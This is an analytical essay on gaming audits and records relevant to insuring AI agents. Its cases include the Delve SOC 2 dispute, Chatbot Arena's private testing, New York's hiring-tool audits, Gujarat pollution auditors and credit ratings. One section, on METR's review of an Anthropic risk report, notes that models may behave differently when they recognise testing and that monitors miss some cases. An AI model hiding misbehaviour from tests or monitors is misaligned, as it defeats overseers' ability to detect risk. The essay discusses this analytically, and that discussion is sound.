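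I put less weight than Burnat and Davidson do on ranking audits above the other remedies. In their equations, reporting and liability add to mitigation in the same way as an independent audit. With the example's numbers, 0.42 of exposure from any of the three would eliminate harm. The choice among them depends on which a government or customer can make strong enough in practice, and the model can't be used to determine that.

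The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a sale depends only on reaching the floor, so the vendor stops there. This is a strong assumption, since the customer in the model can see how much mitigation the vendor has done before it buys, but ignores it. If the store chain paid extra for an agent with hard limits in its payment software, Marlpit would have a reason to build them even without a regulator. The second assumption is that penalties require evidence and the vendor partly controls how much evidence there is, so it does too little mitigation. Lock-in makes this worse but isn't essential.

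The model also has one vendor and one round of sales, so it leaves out competitors and the damage a bad product does to a vendor's reputation. Burnat and Davidson did not fit the model's numbers to any real market.

A floor on auditability has some value in this model because auditability makes evidence more likely. For a customer so locked in that it does not monitor, raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase mitigation from 0.18 to 0.39, below the 0.60 needed to prevent all harm. The vendor would still provide only the minimum auditability required.

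### Pass marks and premium bands

A pass mark rewards only the improvements that carry a company across it. Suppose Marlpit's insurer gives a £5,000 discount to any agent that pays out on no more than 2% of forbidden refund requests. Cutting the rate from 2.1% to 1.9% earns the discount, but cutting it further to 0.5% earns nothing more, even though it prevents far more bad refunds. A company at 6% may decide that trying to reach 2% isn't worth the effort.

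Improving the record is also most useful when the system narrowly misses the threshold. If Marlpit's true rate is 2.3%, a test of 1,000 messages will show 2% or less about three times in ten by luck. If Marlpit runs the test four times and submits the best result, it has about a three in four chance of getting the discount. An agent with a true rate of 6% would have almost no chance of getting it this way.

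The United States has run a large insurance scheme with bands, the Community Rating System, since the early 1990s. Towns earn points for reducing or publicising flood risk, and their residents get cheaper federal flood insurance. In the highest-risk zones, the discount rises by five percentage points at each band, usually every 500 points, up to 45%. A town that goes from 1,490 to 1,500 points raises the discount in those zones from 10% to 15%, but the next 499 points do not raise it further.

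Sadiq and Noonan, in *Local capacity and resilience to flooding*, explain why towns' scores should bunch just above the minimum for each discount. Compared with a smooth scale, bands lead some towns to do more to reach the next discount and others to cut back to the lowest score that keeps their current one, so total effort could go up or down. Compared with having no discounts, bands give towns no reason to cut back, though some will stay in the middle of a band because reaching the next one costs too much. Zahran, Brody and colleagues (2010), in *Non-linear incentives, plan design, and flood mitigation*, found this kind of response in Florida. After adjusting for flood history and local conditions, they concluded that towns were "discount-seeking" and that the bands partly drove their efforts. Auditors of Indian factories similarly reported pollution readings bunched just under the legal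 limit.

A town that raises ten houses above flood level to qualify for a discount has still protected those houses, so bunching doesn't show that the work was worthless. Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) analysed 22 years of data on the flood scheme and found that claims were lower by roughly the size of the discount. Towns with a 15% discount, for example, had 18% lower flood damages than towns outside the scheme. Between 1998 and 2020, the estimated reduction in claims was $10.1 billion, compared with $10.0 billion in discounts.

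The points were a poorer guide to which activities helped. Floodproofing or raising buildings, and buying out or relocating those on the floodplain, were associated with 25–30% less in claims. Many other activities had no discernible effect, although some, such as promoting flood insurance, were never meant to reduce damage. Outreach is presumably much cheaper than buyouts or flood protection, and Sadiq and Noonan report that 90% of participating towns earned credit for outreach projects, compared with only 23% for buyouts and relocation and 11% for flood protection.

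It is also unclear how much the discounts changed what towns did. Scientific American's *Cities ‘Game’ Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk* judged that the scheme does little to encourage adaptation to rising seas. This could be true even if Gourevitch and Pinter's figures are right, because some towns may have received discounts for work they would have done anyway. An insurer that gave careful AI companies a discount would face the same uncertainty. Those companies' claims might be lower, and the price fair, even if the discount hadn't made any agent safer.

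### Giving a score less weight than it seems to deserve

An insurer could replace premium bands with a smooth scale, so that every improvement in the score lowers the premium. This removes the jump in price at each band's threshold, but it also means that improving the record without improving the system saves a little money at every score. The insurer then has to decide how much each point should change the premium.

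The obvious answer is to give the score as much weight as its power to predict risk justifies. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this is too much when companies can manipulate the score. In their model each company has a true quality and a separate ability to game. The score it reports is:

score = true quality + (manipulability × weight on the score × gaming ability)

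Companies game the score more when the insurer gives it more weight. Because some game it more than others, the insurer can't tell whether a high score belongs to a safe company or to one that is good at gaming. If they all gamed it equally, the insurer could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information.

Suppose the insurer first studies scores that companies produced before any reward existed. In that data, one extra point of score goes with one extra point of quality, so the insurer gives the score a weight of 1. Companies then start gaming the score, which makes it a worse guide to quality. The insurer collects new data and lowers the weight, companies respond, and the process repeats until the weight settles, at 0.68 in Frankel and Kartik's example. At that weight, one extra point of score goes with 0.68 extra points of quality, so the insurer has no reason to change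 the weight again.

The insurer would still do better with a weight of 0.59. A small cut from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy, because 0.68 was already the best weight for the existing scores. The cut also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss. With less gaming, the best weight for the new data would be 0.74, but the insurer has to keep using 0.59.

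If ignoring the score gives an average squared error of 1, their formula gives an error of about 0.32 when the score has a weight of 0.68, and about 0.29 when the weight is 0.59. Taking the score at face value, with a weight of 1, gives an error of at least 1, so it is no better than ignoring the score. In this example, most of the benefit comes from recognising that companies game the score at all, and lowering the weight further to 0.59 reduces the error only slightly more.

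Frankel and Kartik's results suggest that when a decision rests on several measures, the ones that are easiest to manipulate should lose the most weight. In their example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on the share of available credit in use, if the history is harder to manipulate. An insurer assessing Marlpit might give little weight to screenshots the company picked and more to a test with messages the company had never seen.

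The argument assumes that work aimed at the score is pure gaming and that the insurer wants only an accurate estimate of risk. If some of that work makes the agent safer, a larger weight may be worth the loss of accuracy, as when Marlpit has separate safety and compliance teams.

Competition makes it hard for an insurer to hold the weight at 0.59, because doing so means charging companies with good scores more than its own data justify. A rival can use a higher weight and win those customers with lower prices. As other insurers follow, gaming increases and the weight moves back towards 0.68. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that holding the weight down in a competitive market may take government intervention or collusion among the firms.

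## What has been seen so far among AI and software companies?

Evidence about doubtful records at AI and software companies comes from a dispute over security reports, New York City's hiring law, a public ranking of chatbots, and an outside review of one developer's account of its own risks. None of it documents an AI developer gaming an audit to lower an insurance premium. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because few developers have had much to gain from it while most insurers still price on size or revenue, and an insurer that caught one cheating could settle the matter privately.

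Gaming leaves more evidence when a company uses the record to win customers, because many buyers see the same document. The most detailed example is the dispute over Delve, a startup that helped other startups get security reports.

### Why startups went to Delve

Small software companies often pay for a SOC 2 report because large customers won't buy without one. Chio (2026) writes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that purchasing teams demand the report, sales teams hurry to get it, and nobody looks much further once the vendor has handed it over. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, so he gains if buyers trust these reports less. A startup in this position benefits as soon as it has the report, and it gains little from an auditor who finds problems unless it wants to fix them or expects a customer to read the report closely.

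Dozens of software vendors now promise to speed up SOC 2 audits. Their tools can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves the auditor from sorting through screenshots and spreadsheets. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 report, so some have built networks of accounting firms that can. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reported accountants' fears that this arrangement pushes auditors to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, one of the firms that audit for AIUC-1, said some reports follow a template so closely that any five would differ only in the client's logo. He named no firm, and Schellman competes with the cheaper auditors he was criticising.

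Delve was one of these software vendors. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build it, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It joined Y Combinator, a programme for startups, and was later valued at $300 million. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* reported more than 500 customers. When Delve defended itself in 2026, it said it had more than 1,700. Several customers were AI companies, including Lovable, whose product writes software from a description.

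### What DeepDelver alleged

DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous former client, alleged in *Delve*, a Substack post published in March, that Delve invented evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and sent clients to audit firms that signed whatever they received. People at other client companies helped with the research.

The post says Delve first quoted DeepDelver's own company $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the company said it was considering a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, a simulated attack on the company's systems. As soon as the company logged in, before it had done any work, it could publish a web page listing its security measures. The page listed a penetration test and practice runs at recovering data, neither of which ever happened. For the audit, the company accepted ready-made policies, minutes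 of a board meeting that had not happened, and a risk assessment with ten default risks. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve recorded training, background checks and secure laptops for employees who had done nothing.

By this account, the client also took part in the gaming. DeepDelver admits that the client knew its new policies described security it didn't have, and adopted them because rewriting them would have taken too long. Delve's software later used those policies to answer a customer's security questionnaire, and the client kept quiet about the false answers.

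The effect on sales depended on the buyer. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies ticked a box without ever looking at the report or the web page. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The company had no honest version to send, so it hurriedly tried to do the work properly and lost several deals while the buyers waited. This account comes from one anonymous client, but the buyers who only ticked a box behaved much like the customers in Burnat and Davidson's model.

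The wider allegations are based on leaked files. In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred clients that a publicly accessible Delve spreadsheet contained links to their confidential audit reports. DeepDelver analysed the text of 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak.

The best-known figure from that analysis, 493 of 494 reports, is the number of files in which DeepDelver found one line about an "Endpoint Security Solution". An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appears in 492. These counts point to a common template but do not measure how much of each report was the same, because two reports can share both sentences and differ elsewhere. Chio, for example, misreads the figure by writing that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver separately claims that only four elements changed from client to client: a signature, a short description of the company,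 a network diagram and a chart of key staff.

A common template is fairly innocent when it describes ordinary security measures, since many startups use the same ones, but it is much harder to defend when it contains test results. The leak included 259 Type II reports, in which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, in these cases three months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 list the same four controls as impossible to test because the relevant event had not occurred. According to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff significantly or lost a customer. The fourth control was cyber insurance. For this one, the auditor wrote that no cyber incident had occurred, which is irrelevant because an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy.

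Suppose only 5% of software companies lose a customer in any three months, which is surely too low. If the companies are independent, the chance that none of 259 loses a customer is 0.95^259, or about 1 in 600,000. Somebody almost certainly wrote that result without checking it for every client.

DeepDelver's most damaging claim is that some of the drafts already contained the auditor's verdict, test procedures and results while still lacking the client's signature, description and diagram.

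### How Delve answered

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issues audit reports. It said that Delve collects information from the client, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the client to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Parts of this account agree with the claims it disputes.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What Delve has acknowledged |
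|---|---|---|
| Reports came from one template | Overlap is normal, and auditors supply the templates | The reports share structure and language |
| Drafts contained conclusions before any audit | Independent auditors test controls and issue the final opinion | Clients receive a draft before the auditors' tests |
| Ready-made board minutes and risk assessments were fake evidence | They were starting points for clients to revise | Delve supplied these documents |
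| The auditors were "certification mills" | They were established, accredited firms, and clients could choose their own | Delve later said it was removing firms that fell below its standards |
| Delve faked records for employees who had done nothing | Delve does not fake evidence | Nothing |

By its own account, Delve has controls tested after the draft is written, but it did not explain in its response how a draft could already contain finished results. An auditor could in principle test a company's controls before the company writes its description, which would explain a draft with results and a blank description, but that is not the order Delve described.

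The dispute is therefore about what the auditors did before they signed. DeepDelver alleges that they signed the prewritten text mostly unchanged, which would make the final reports false regardless of who drafted them. If the auditors instead tested each client's controls and replaced the prewritten results with their own, the drafts were careless templates. The auditors' working papers for each client should show which happened.

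Delve's position softened within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered all active customers free new audits and penetration tests, and stopped any automation that interacted with audit work. He also promised to make it very clear that ready-made minutes and risk assessments were only starting points. None of this is an admission of fraud, but halting the automation is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that nothing about the process was unusual.

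Kaushik also argued that DeepDelver was not a genuine whistleblower. He believes that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed invented claims with others taken out of context. That may be true, and it would be a reason to be wary of how the post selected its screenshots, but the files themselves could still be genuine. Kaushik calls the leaked spreadsheet "our audit tracking spreadsheet", and in December he had told clients that it contained links to draft audit reports.

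### What investors, customers, accountants and courts have done

The Tech reported that Y Combinator removed Delve from its public directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". According to Inc., three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. These were business decisions made under heavy publicity, so they are weak evidence about what happened in the audits. The results of the free re-audits would be more useful, especially if the new auditors recorded which controls were missing when they started.

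Leaving Delve may not solve a client's problem. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal exposure. A startup that told customers about an audit it never really had could face legal claims, even if Delve misled it.

American accounting firms have other accountants inspect samples of their work, a system called peer review. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted these reviewers to the risks of SOC 2 platforms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's audits have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, a reviewer should normally conclude that the audits did not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to review completed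 audits.

According to the alert, a single file is often not enough evidence, because a templated report looks ordinary until it is compared with another. A reviewer who notices a warning sign, such as an implausibly short timetable, may therefore compare about five audits supervised by different partners. The guidance does not name Delve, and peer review can't be used to discipline a software platform that isn't an accounting firm.

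AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews from 1 June. More recently, the AICPA proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Better criteria could improve an honest audit but would not help much where an auditor signs without testing.

Delve also became a defendant in a federal class action in Texas in April 2026. The case grew out of a data breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, attackers stole the credentials used to publish updates to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. They released two malicious versions, which stayed available for about 40 minutes and gave them access to Mercor's systems. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve and displayed them to users. Mercor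 was not a Delve client, so the plaintiffs have to argue that it was harmed by trusting another company's certificates.

The complaint cites at least 494 fabricated reports, the same as the number of SOC 2 files in the leak, so the figure probably comes from DeepDelver and should not count as a second source. The plaintiffs also treat LiteLLM's decision to seek new certification through Vanta, a Delve competitor, as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate. But LiteLLM may simply have wanted to avoid being associated with Delve at the time. The plaintiffs would still have to connect the certificates to the breach, since attackers can steal a password even from a company with a sound audit.

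No court had found Delve liable when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case, and in late May Chio still called the allegations unproven. But the lawsuit could settle some of the facts. If it reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs could ask for the auditors' working papers.

If DeepDelver is right, Delve is a very close match for gaming a record that controls market access, because clients needed a document to sell to buyers who demanded it, and a supplier provided it without the work behind it. The case is a weaker guide to audits of AI systems, because a SOC 2 report covers how a company protects data, not how often its AI agent makes mistakes. Prewritten minutes would not get an agent through AIUC-1's technical tests, though they might help with the parts of that standard that rely only on documents.

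### The missing audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law regulates employers, but it also affects vendors' access to the market, because employers have little reason to buy a tool they cannot legally use.

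The audits centre on the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked how employers responded in the first months. They had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had a visible audit.

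The study could not establish whether the missing audits reflected widespread disobedience. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer is the first to decide whether its tool does. An employer whose audit the students didn't find may use no such software, may use software to rank every applicant but maintain that its recruiters make up their own minds, may be breaking the law, or may have published an audit on a page that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit does not show whether an employer has complied.

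Nearly all the audits that did appear reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may score that well, or employers with lower ratios may not have published their audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36 employers commissioned audits, and that 18 of them got ratios below 0.8 and then dropped the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them. The public would see 18 favorable reports, just as it would if only 18 employers had ever been audited. The published audits also wouldn't show whether the other employers had stopped using a biased tool, which is what the law was meant to achieve, or had gamed the record by continuing to use it and hiding the result.

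*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found weak enforcement by the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied heavily on complaints, which is a poor way to find unaudited tools because an applicant who never received a notice usually doesn't know that software was involved.

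The 17 violations in the Comptroller's count are only potential ones, since the auditors could not be sure that every tool fell under the law. Even so, the city found only 1, which suggests its count is a poor guide to how many violations there were.

An audit under Local Law 144 closely resembles a record that sets access, because the law requires the audit before use. Most of the evidence, though, concerns employers who published nothing, and it doesn't show that any of them tampered with an audit. The practical lesson for insurers and buyers is that when a rule lets companies decide whether they need an audit, those with the most to hide can easily avoid one, leaving no document for anyone to question.

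### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, offers much more direct evidence that AI developers choose among their test results. Its users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The operator combines millions of these votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers quote their rankings when they launch a model, and the press repeats them.

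*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had been able to test many versions of a model in private and publish only the result they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

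Picking the best score from 27 versions raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each measured score differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Marlpit did the same on a smaller scale when it ran its refund test on four days and reported the best result.

The chosen version keeps that advantage from lucky votes if its private votes count toward the public ranking, but loses it if voting starts afresh. Even then, the developer would still benefit from having learned which version Arena's voters prefer, and their taste for friendly or confident answers may have little to do with whether the answers are right.

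The large developers also received far more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could be real improvement at answering the public's questions, but the researchers see a risk that developers fit their models to Arena's users without making the models better in general.

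The operator, LMArena, rejected the study. Ion Stoica, one of its founders, said it contained "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis", according to TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* (2025). LMArena replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the statistical objection. LMArena could keep unreleased models off the ranking and still state, next to each published score, how many versions the developer had tried.

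Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer that had entered models in the ranking and began asking questions after one seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclose this, and also that Cohere later ran private versions itself to measure the effect. Their incentive to find unfairness is a reason for caution about the broader charge of favouritism, but it matters less for the count of 27 private versions.

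Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version of a model was the one available to the public. The two had already differed in the case of Llama 4. The Verge reported in April 2025 that Meta had advertised a high ranking for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the model people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policies. In insurance, the equivalent would be Marlpit giving the auditor a refund agent tuned to be polite and selling shops a different one.

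To stop selective publication, the researchers want every submitted score to stay public permanently, including scores for private versions, and they suggest limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. An insurer could similarly ask a company to disclose every test run from the past year, but it would still need a way to learn about runs done on the company's own computers.

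Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case of selective reporting by AI developers, though it is only loosely connected to access or price. A high ranking brings publicity and perhaps customers, but no law requires one, and a developer with a poor ranking can still sell its model. The case is best read as evidence of what large AI companies do when a test allows repeated private attempts. They would presumably be more tempted to report selectively if £5,000 or a sales contract depended on the result.

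### A public report and the evidence behind it

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks posed by its Claude models. In one, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of that argument in October 2026, after seeing material that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

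METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a developer can report every result honestly and still give a misleading picture.

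Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring but still gotten the overall level of risk about right.

This isn't evidence of gaming. A developer can have good reasons to withhold examples of monitoring failures, since the examples might show an attacker, or a future model, what the monitors miss. Anthropic also let METR see the examples and publish a critical review, which would be odd if it were trying to protect a flattering record. The review is a good example of what reviewers can add when they have the non-public access that Brundage and colleagues call for.

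The risk report is also a poor example of a record that sets access or price, because it is a developer's public account of its own models, not a certificate that buyers or insurers require. But the examples withheld from the public version could matter a good deal in underwriting. An insurer offering Anthropic a large policy could ask to see them under a confidentiality agreement, while an insurer covering Marlpit, whose refund agent might run on a Claude model, would probably have only the public version.

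## What happened in other fields where a passing audit gave access?

Evidence on gaming is much stronger in some older fields than in AI, because researchers could compare the record with a separate measurement or with what happened later. A good record was valuable in these fields too. Factories needed an audit to stay open, drivers needed a passing test to keep their cars on the road, and companies needed good ratings to sell bonds to many investors.

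### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, in western India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year or risk closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and reported to the state regulator.

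The system's formal safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years and allowed the regulator to strike off any who filed false reports. They also barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

But the prices suggested that some auditors were not doing the work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the industry told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–$300).

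To check the auditors' work, the researchers had engineering colleges do back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The table shows the results for particles in chimney smoke at factories under the ordinary system. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
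| From 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if factories had been cleaning up only as much as the law demanded. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that looked compliant without attracting attention. Auditors even did this for some very clean factories, probably because inventing an ordinary figure was cheaper than documenting an unusually good one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

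The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them stayed under the old system and the rest followed new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the second group, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges retook a random 20% of the readings without warning to check them. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

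The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

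Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

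The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and less than three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Pollution could fall without many more factories obeying the law, as one measure of organic waste in water shows. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but back-checks at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave a typical factory far above the limit.

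The dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts, and they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator responded with a closure warning or a disconnection over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were below 1.5 times the limit. In Burnat and Davidson's model, too, an audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on the findings. An AI insurer that collected accurate scores but charged everyone the same premium would probably see little improvement.

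### Why the trial can't identify which change worked

Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once. To separate the effects, they would have needed groups with different combinations, such as random assignment without back-checks, or back-checks with the old way of paying. Their sample was too small to divide into that many groups.

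The changes may also work only in combination. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some back-checks. If the researchers assigned auditors at random but kept the fee at 24,000 rupees, many auditors could not afford to take the measurements. If they raised the fee without adding back-checks, auditors might keep the extra money and skip the measurements.

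Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but they all became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. There is weaker evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system became more accurate at factories under that system, perhaps because they realised that they could be back-checked there too.

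### Emissions tests in New York

A garage that tests cars has hundreds of customers, compared with the few dozen clients a pollution auditor may have, and each customer can easily go elsewhere the next year. New York State licenses private garages to run its emissions tests and fixes the price, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the period researchers studied. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. A test earns a garage little compared with the repair work that a loyal customer brings, and failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

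In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, and adjusted for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of tests failed, each extra competitor removed a little over 1% of the failures. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

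The researchers did not retest the cars' exhaust, and a higher pass rate could have had an innocent cause, so they looked for patterns that cheating would explain. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when competitors were nearby. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

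The most useful comparison for AI comes from a small difference in how emissions tests treat older and newer cars. A computer reads the faults stored in the car's diagnostic system. A mechanic can erase these shortly before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready, while newer cars could have only one that wasn't ready, which made it harder to pass by erasing the faults.

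Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by close to zero for the newer ones. Owners chose and paid the garage in both cases, so a test that is harder to manipulate can remove much of the harm from competition even if the auditor's incentives stay the same. A garage can still cheat by plugging the computer into a different car. Bennett and colleagues cite a case in Atlanta where this method was used to pass 1,400 faulty vehicles in five months.

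### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The company selling a bond usually pays for the rating, and it wants a high one because many pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only bonds rated "investment grade". The agency wants to protect its reputation so that investors trust its ratings.

For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Many policymakers expected competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this by comparing industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly.

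Ratings from the two older agencies rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five, or one in nine after the researchers adjusted for each firm's finances. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, firms below investment grade had 7.7 times the three-year default risk of investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times the risk where it was high.

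Competition may have raised ratings by reducing the future profits an agency can expect from a good name, which gives it less reason to protect its reputation. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several such explanations, including growth in borrowing, and found little support for them.

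Studies disagree on whether competition inflates credit ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth with a different adjustment for hidden differences between industries, and found no sign that it had inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller rival, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Competition between auditors is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not always lower standards.

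The evidence of inflated ratings is more direct for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into layers. Investors in the top layer get paid first, so that layer can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the loans are risky. The bank gains if the rating agency allows a larger AAA layer.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA layers that a leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with those its own main model supported, and found that the agency often approved larger ones. The following figures come from an earlier draft (Griffin and Tang, 2009) and may differ from those in the final paper. For the fifth of CDOs that looked worst in the model, it supported a AAA layer of about 43% of the pool, but the agency approved 69%. For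 the best fifth, the model supported about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing.

An analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, for instance if a CDO has insurance that the model doesn't include. Griffin and Tang found that such factors did not explain the adjustments well. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades later, which would be surprising if the analysts had adjusted the ratings because of reassuring information that wasn't in the model. The agencies denied lowering their standards to please customers, and S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that his firm had done so. The study shows that the ratings were too generous, but it can't establish what the analysts intended.

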